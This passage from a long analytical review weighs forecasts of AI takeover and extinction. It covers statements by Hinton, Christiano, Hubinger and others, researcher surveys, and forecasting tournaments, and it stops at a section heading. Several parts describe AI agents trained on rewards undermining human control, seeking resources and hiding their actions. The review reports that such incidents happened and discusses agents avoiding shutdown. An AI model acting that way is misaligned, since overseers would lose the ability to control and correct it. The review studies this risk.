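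Hinton's nearest-term prediction is for a much smaller event than extinction. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian in early November 2026. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style “Blackout”* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he meant an attack on power generation, not necessarily a nuclear accident. AI systems alone, or people using them, would take down electricity grids or the financial system for an extended period. Hinton thinks humanity could recover from this, so the prediction does not replace his estimate for extinction. He also thinks it might make world leaders pay attention.

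### Whose three years, and whose 18 months

In November 2026, the press attributed two timelines to Hinton that both came from Christiano's Toronto lectures. In the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, the only timeline Hinton gives as his own is 10 years for AI to become smarter than people.

La Nouvelle Tribune reported correctly that Hinton was relaying someone else's warning. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, based on a Telegraph story, presented the three-year timeline in its headline as the message Hinton would take to European leaders, although the article quotes him crediting Christiano. It opens by stating that superintelligent AI will take over within three years and kill people unless someone stops it. Head Topics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years* attributed the warning to Hinton in its headline and changed the takeover described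 in the lecture to extinction.

Head Topics also reported that Hinton had concluded the threat might materialize within 18 months. Hinton actually said that Christiano "sort of says" this and that it is terrifying. He took the warning seriously enough to plan to repeat it to heads of government, but the forecast was Christiano's, so the story contains one estimate rather than two.

### Christiano's numbers in full

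Christiano has given more figures than most people in this debate, and they show how easily numbers from one person can look contradictory.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano about AI takeover. Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2023), lists Christiano's "relatively modest timelines" as a 15 percent chance by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture most of a star's energy. These figures estimate when extremely powerful AI would arrive, not the chance that it would do harm.

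Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 (Christiano, 2026). In it, he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He called the estimate "all-things-considered," so it includes his guess about how companies and governments will behave.

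In 2023 Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that extremely powerful AI would exist by 2030. In 2026 he gave the same chance that humanity would have permanently lost control of AI by September 2029. The two estimates are far from equivalent, because he expects the loss of control to come through AI far more capable than today's. He must therefore think the arrival of such AI by then is more likely than 15 percent, and probably much more likely.

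The September figures also imply that the risk rises. The chance of getting through the first year safely is 0.96, and the chance of getting through all three is 0.85. If h is the annual risk in each of the two later years, then

0.96 × (1 − h)² = 0.85

(1 − h)² = 0.885

h = 1 − 0.941 = 0.059

Assuming the two later years are equally dangerous, the risk is therefore about 5.9 percent in each of them and about 7 percent over 18 months. BetaKit reported that Christiano warned in his second lecture of "material risk" within six to 18 months. If he still held his September view, he thought a takeover in that period was possible but unlikely.

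His statements line up as follows:

| Occasion | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 2023 | Arrival of extremely powerful AI | By 2030; by 2040 | 15%; 40% | None listed |
| Statement, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | All things considered |
| First lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | Realistic policy responses |
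| First lecture | AI takeover | None given | About 50% | Development as fast and as easy as possible |
| Second lecture | AI takeover | Six to 18 months | "Material risk" | None given |
| Podcast, November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | No slowdown |
| Podcast | Loss of control | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None given |
| Podcast | Loss of control | One year | Well above 10% | Full speed, no major precautions |

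The 2023 figures and the one-in-three estimate are about the arrival of a technology. All the others are about practically the same event, because an AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, is an irreversible loss of control.

In November he told Patel, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that the world was looking at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year." This does not establish that his estimate for the coming year had risen from the 4 percent he gave in September. People who compare probabilities this roughly usually think in ratios, and by ratio 4 percent is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, since 10 is two and a half times 4 and 4 is four times 1. His opinion may have shifted, but the remark is also consistent with no change.

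The coin-flip estimate applies only if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano did not specify whether it covers the same three years as his 15 percent estimate. If it does, full-speed development can have at most a 30 percent chance, since 0.30 × 0.50 is already 0.15 and leaves no risk for any slower path. The 15 percent estimate would therefore rely on a fairly strong expectation that somebody will slow development down. A reader who doubts this would get a risk closer to 50 percent from the same testimony.

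### Why he changed his mind

Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe, according to Semafor. In his September statement he gave two reasons for his alarm.

One was automated research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano's own forecast was several months to several years. Once AI does the research, each improvement in AI also improves the researchers working on the next one. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought this feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

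His other reason was that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for high scores. This could lead an agent to undermine human control, seek resources and hide its actions if doing so raises its score. Christiano had considered this a theoretical possibility for years, and he thought that summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, showed it was more than theoretical.

In November, according to Infobae, he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. AI systems completed about 40 percent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 percent a year earlier. He also argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. He had raised his estimate of the chance that a sustained acceleration was possible from 50 percent to about two-thirds, though he described the data behind it as low-confidence.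 On Patel's podcast he also cited METR's November report on Anthropic, which he took as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled within six to 12 months.

This is good evidence about speed, with two reservations. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and Christiano concedes that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. The METR report also relies on data that outsiders cannot inspect. Mowshowitz considers the report roughly what anyone following the public trends would have expected, so it mostly confirms those trends.

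There is much less evidence that rapid AI progress would lead to a takeover than that progress will be rapid. Christiano argues that humanity might not recover if a far more capable model did what OpenAI's agents did in July. Mowshowitz broadly shares his concern but suspects that many people would reject this claim, and he describes several ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking more control, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. No benchmark measures how likely those outcomes are, so two people could agree on every number in Christiano's lectures and still differ tenfold on the chance of a takeover.

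Christiano wrote in September that his figures express "subjective beliefs" and are "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates," and he repeated the caveat in his first lecture. He also admits that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. His testimony is more credible because he revised his view against his earlier leaning, but the revision is also a reason to expect his numbers to change again.

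### Warnings from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." This claim reports what his colleagues think and gives no probability. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he also warned in a Wall Street Journal interview that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 under some of the most aggressive scenarios.

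Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the same week that he agreed with Coxon. Of the chance that AI kills all humans, he said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also reports that in a follow-up he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His colleague Samuel Marks thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years," and added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

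The Korea Times attributes Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic in its summary, but to Hubinger alone in the article itself. In its August assessment, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from its models as low, though with less confidence than before. These positions are compatible because Anthropic was assessing existing systems, while Hubinger was thinking about ones nobody has built yet.

Amodei's September warning has the shortest horizon of any from a company head, six to 12 months. The damage he feared is hundreds of times the threshold in California's law but far short of extinction.

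### Longer horizons and extreme odds

In October 2025, Bengio predicted that major risks from AI models could appear in five to 10 years, possibly sooner, unless independent experts looked more closely at how companies handle safety. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes this prediction. Fortune first published the article in October 2025 and ran it again in May 2026, so someone who read only the later version would probably count the years from the wrong date. Fortune's headline also has "extinction" within 10 years where Bengio predicted "major risks".

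Bengio told the podcaster Wiblin that even a 1 percent chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. Most disputes about forecasting don't affect this argument, since few experts would confidently put the risk well below 1 percent. But it leaves open how much a government should give up to remove a 1 percent risk, and whether the government has to act this year or could wait five years.

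Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is much more pessimistic. When an interviewer asked in October 2026 whether humans might not be around in 10 years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade." That is at least 6.7 percent a year. Business Today adds that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade, which is good evidence that he means what he says. It also suggests that he became pessimistic long before today's models existed, so his estimate is less useful than Christiano's for judging how recent evidence should change someone's opinion.

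Someone can expect superintelligence soon without expecting disaster. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Reed (2026) reports that Irving also thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working through the transition to superintelligence.

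The public record of AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic's warning is less detailed than the coverage suggests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) describes an essay he addressed to his loved ones about threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. "Risk to humanity" could mean a 50 percent chance of widespread unemployment or of extinction, which are very different forecasts. The headline also states no condition, so readers cannot tell from it whether he expects those odds regardless of what governments do.

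The most extreme estimates are the least useful. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999 percent, according to Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030*. That is odds of about 100 million to one. To move to even odds, he would need evidence 100 million times more likely in a world where humanity survives than in one where it does not. Jensen Huang's figure for 2030 is 0 percent, which no evidence can raise under the rules of probability. Presumably Huang meant "negligible" and Yampolskiy "almost certain," in which case the figures add nothing to those words.

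The main dated warnings, roughly from the shortest horizon to the longest, are these:

| Speaker and position | Date | Event | Horizon | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 6 to 12 months | None given | Concerns what they could do |
| Hinton, University of Toronto | November 2026 | Long blackout or financial collapse, recoverable | By the end of 2027 | None given | None given |
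| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | All things considered |
| Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | September 2026 | Everyone killed | End of the decade | None given | Future systems only |
| Jurkovic, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | "Risk to humanity" | By 2030 | 50% | Not in the headline |
| Bengio, Université de Montréal | October 2025 | Major risks from AI models | 5 to 10 years | None given | Without closer independent scrutiny |
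| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | All humans killed | 10 years | Over 10% | Superintelligence, not current models |
| Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | October 2026 | Humans no longer around | 10 years | Over 50% | Superintelligence |
| Hinton, University of Toronto | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | None reported |

Only Hubinger and Soares gave probabilities for the same event over the same period. Both gave minimums, which differ by a factor of five.

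### How much weight testimony can carry

In these statements, the experts' descriptions of their own field are often more valuable than their forecasts. When Hubinger writes that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he is describing the field and the company he works in, which he is in an excellent position to know about. Outsiders have good reason to believe him about the lack of a plan, but much less reason to rely on his 10 percent estimate, because it is a judgment about a future that nobody has observed.

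An insurer can calculate a 0.3 percent annual chance of a house fire from records of many houses, but there are no records of worlds that built superintelligence. Events will not soon show whose estimate is better, either. Suppose a skeptic gives 1 percent where Christiano gives 15 percent, and three years pass without a loss of control. Christiano had given that outcome a probability of 0.85 and the skeptic 0.99, so it would favor the skeptic by a factor of only 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16. Someone who initially found the two equally credible would now give the skeptic about a 54 percent chance of being the one who was right.

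Agreement among these five speakers is also much weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because they read the same incident reports and listen to each other. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, while Hinton was repeating a figure from Anthropic and later passed on Christiano's.

Some of these experts and organizations may have reasons to overstate the danger, while others may understate their fears in public. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Infobae cites Gizmodo's point that some safety organizations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Neither suspicion clearly fits Christiano, who says he holds no OpenAI shares. Users of the forum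 LessWrong who discussed his September statement believed that his board seat had made him soften his language. Coxon likewise claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

News selection mostly favors alarming estimates. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, but an employee who thinks the risk is 1 percent and stays in the job doesn't make the news. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 of 100 experts put some risk at 2 percent and the other 10 put it at 50 percent. If reporters are ten times as likely to quote each alarmed expert, a typical set of 190 quotations will include 100 from the alarmed experts and 90 from the others. The average estimate will be about 27 percent in the quotations, compared with 6.8 percent among the experts, and the median will be 50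 percent instead of 2 percent, even though every quotation is accurate.

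## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this distortion because the organizers put the same questions to everyone on a list, including researchers whom reporters would not contact. The newest large survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the average answer was 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts asked, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

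Serious concern about extinction therefore goes well beyond the few people who appear in the news. Staff of the frontier companies probably make up too small a share of the sample for a wish to promote those companies to explain much of it. But respondents disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 83 percent of respondents, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

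### Who gets the questions

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. For the 2024 round, it emailed 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10 percent. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. Each participant gets a random subset of the questions, which keeps the form short and lets the organizers try different wordings on comparable groups.

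The series began in 2016 with a list of 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The questions have hardly changed since then:

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines that do every task better | Even chance that all occupations can be automated | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | Median 5%, for "extremely bad" outcomes |
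| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The largest shift toward earlier dates came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most respondents in each round are new, so part of any change could come from who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) includes answers from 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task appeared to move later, from 2062 to 2076, though the sample is too small to establish a trend.

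The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that 170 answered. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2040 AI could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The mean year was later, 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance that the long-run result of such AI would be an existential catastrophe.

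Müller and Bostrom also cite a much older poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. Of those who answered a question on the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the basic version of the extinction question, which had no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

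Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 16 percent. If the highest answer were 12 percent instead of 62, the mean would fall to 6 percent, but the median would still be 5.

A median of 5 percent means that half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less and half answered 5 percent or more. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* incorrectly explained the same figure from 2016 as meaning that half of the respondents thought extinction "overwhelmingly likely."

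Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical AI researcher's answer. But someone who thought each of the five invented researchers was equally likely to be right would have to put the risk at the mean, 16 percent, because the 62 percent answer might be right. However, the mean depends heavily on a few high answers, and nobody knows how much thought went into them.

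The median can also exaggerate a change, as it did with the rise in concern between 2023 and 2024. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of the respondents answer 10 percent or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent gave such an answer, depending on the version of the question.

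### How wording changes the answers

Another version of the question in 2023 asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question, and the mean was 19.4 percent. One cause can't be more likely than all causes together, but different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

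The forecast dates are even more sensitive to how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some participants when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." It asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But in 2023 the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years.

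Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some participants may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

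The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being reached. The others got fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts weights the two methods equally to get its published date of 2047. The 17-year gap between the methods is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

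Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked to give their main concern in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can think extinction is 10 percent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

### The people who do not answer

If only 10 percent of the researchers invited to a survey respond, and 51 percent of those respondents give extinction at least a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, depending on what the other 90 percent think.

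A more realistic bias would distort the result less. If researchers who see at least a 10 percent risk were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share of the field would still be about 34 percent, compared with 51 percent of respondents.

A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that it was biased because researchers who see little risk may not have opened it. The 2023 data give this some support, because participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates and were presumably also keener to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a check in which the organizers compared respondents with nonrespondents and found that most demographic groups had answered at similar rates. This rules out some distortions. For example, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines that can do every task 11 years earlier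 than the others did, so a shortage of them would have shifted the overall forecast. But the check can't detect whether researchers worried about extinction were more likely to respond than unworried researchers of the same age and from the same country.

Surveys may also be biased in the opposite direction, because frontier companies publish less than they used to and fewer of their researchers are therefore invited. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. If that holds more widely, a survey with too few company researchers will produce later dates than a representative one would. Company researchers may know better, or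 they may simply have absorbed their employers' expectations.

Unequal response rates raised the average estimate of catastrophic risk in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Of the people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 percent answered, and on average they gave existential catastrophe a 24 percent chance. Only 10 percent of the Greek researchers answered, and their average was 6 percent. The most-cited authors averaged 8 percent. If all four groups had answered at the same rate, the overall average would have been about 12 percent instead of 18.

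### A Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who thinks humanity is more likely than not to be gone within ten years, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of polling the audience before and after the talk. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both polls.

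Before Soares spoke, the median answer to the extinction question was between 40 and 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. That median is about ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, but people who attend a talk with that title are hardly typical.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge other differences besides the sample. They told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. They also asked people to choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number. The lowest range was "under 5 percent" and the middle one was 40 to 60 percent, which may have led unsure people toward the middle.

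Another question in the same poll shows more clearly how the sample affected the results. Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, using its exact wording. Before the talk, 93 percent did, compared with about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

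After the event, the median estimate rose to between 60 and 80 percent. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten experts are too few to prove much, but the pattern is a reason to be careful with polls taken just after respondents have heard one side's best case.

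### How the 2016 dates turned out

Nobody can yet check the extinction estimates, but the 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander graded these predictions in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six of the median dates had proved too early and six too late, about what one would expect from good forecasters. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90 percent range, because AI had still not reached it.

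Predictions in the 2022 round were much less accurate, even though the questions were the same. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the respondents had predicted, and eight fell outside the 90 percent range. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would play poker at the level of a World Series champion in 2027, but a program had already done so in 2019.

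Alexander suspects that respondents mostly choose a delay that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever the current year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved about three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly by luck, because the delays they chose happened to match the speed of progress at the time.

Forecasts for mathematics were much further off. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2023 respondents expected it in about 22 years, or 2045. AI had done this by October 2026, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts, which the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. The release came 40 years before the first date and 19 before the second.

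The respondents have also expected some advances too early, such as folding laundry, so there is no simple correction. But in recent rounds they have mostly erred by expecting progress too late, and the newest date, 2042, comes from answers given before the advances of 2025 and 2026. I would be surprised if the same researchers still gave that date today.

### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts' estimates differ so much. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics.

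Respondents' answers fell into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, which a new benchmark score would not settle.

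Many respondents did not know the arguments for the second view. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

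Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, but his evidence is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that supported the study, and their presence alone would raise the correlation. Reading a short text about AI barely changed participants' opinions, whichever text Field gave them.

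Researchers would probably still disagree if they had better information. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### A century is not three years

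Most of these surveys are little help in judging a warning about the next three years. The basic AI Impacts question has no deadline, and Müller and Bostrom asked about "the long run." One version of the 2023 question set a limit of 100 years. The median answer was again 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent.

The respondents never said that their 5 percent risk was spread evenly over the century. Most of them expected the most capable systems to be decades away and presumably placed most of the danger after that. If the risk were even, it would be about 0.15 percent over three years, a hundredth of Christiano's 15 percent for a loss of control. The closest the respondents came to a short-term forecast was about technology. Together, they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027.

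The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. This is close to the AI Impacts results.

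However, a researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent could both tick "somewhat plausible," so the poll's answers can't be read as probabilities. The poll was also small, and Cybernews ran it less than a month after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers estimated probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but for 24 broad categories of risk, from discrimination to weapons. None of these groups gave a probability for an irreversible loss of control within three years, so their answers neither support nor contradict Christiano's figure.

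## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Surveys like these collect quick answers that nobody scores. In a forecasting tournament, people spend weeks or months on the questions, write down their reasons, and can win money for being accurate or for persuading others. The organizers can later compare the forecasts with what happened, at least for questions with short deadlines.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

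The Forecasting Research Institute, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Tetlock had identified such people in earlier contests on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

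Karger sets out the four stages in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
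4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

The institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030 because it was impractical to wait until as late as 2100 to pay forecasters. This method rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The rationale is that someone who has thought a question through should know what other careful people will conclude. But the method measures how well people predict the group's forecasts, not how well they predict the future. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

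An "AI catastrophe" in the tournament meant that AI causes the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | About 0.004% | 0.004% |

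The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups agreed on the risk from natural disasters. For natural disasters, both groups could start from the record of past asteroid impacts, while AI has no comparable record.

Part of that gap may come from who took part. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has long worried about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If unworried experts were the most likely to leave, that alone would have raised the expert median.

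Estimates of very small probabilities are also unstable. When the institute asked members of the public about the probability of extinction, the median answer was 5 percent on one version of the form and 1 in 15 million on another that asked for odds. The wording or the printed examples may explain the difference. Regular forecasters are probably less suggestible, but nobody has shown by how much.

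### Four months of argument

The organizers wanted to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce an agreed estimate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The two groups did not reach one, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither materially changed the other's views.

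They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if they honestly expected slow progress followed by a sharp acceleration. Some participants instead blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes from teammates and replies that took more than a week.

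The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 11 people skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the concerned group put it at about 25 percent. The two groups barely converged, even though participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, Karger thinks, understood each other's arguments well by the end.

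The institute also asked which events by 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question it found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would lead the skeptics to raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only a 1 percent chance, so their expected increase was about 0.009 of a percentage point.

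The two groups disagreed far less about the long run. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction or a comparably terrible outcome, such as the loss of half the population with a large drop in wellbeing. Their dispute was largely about timing, and a skeptic with these views could support safety research but see no reason to hurry.

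### Checking the forecasts against events

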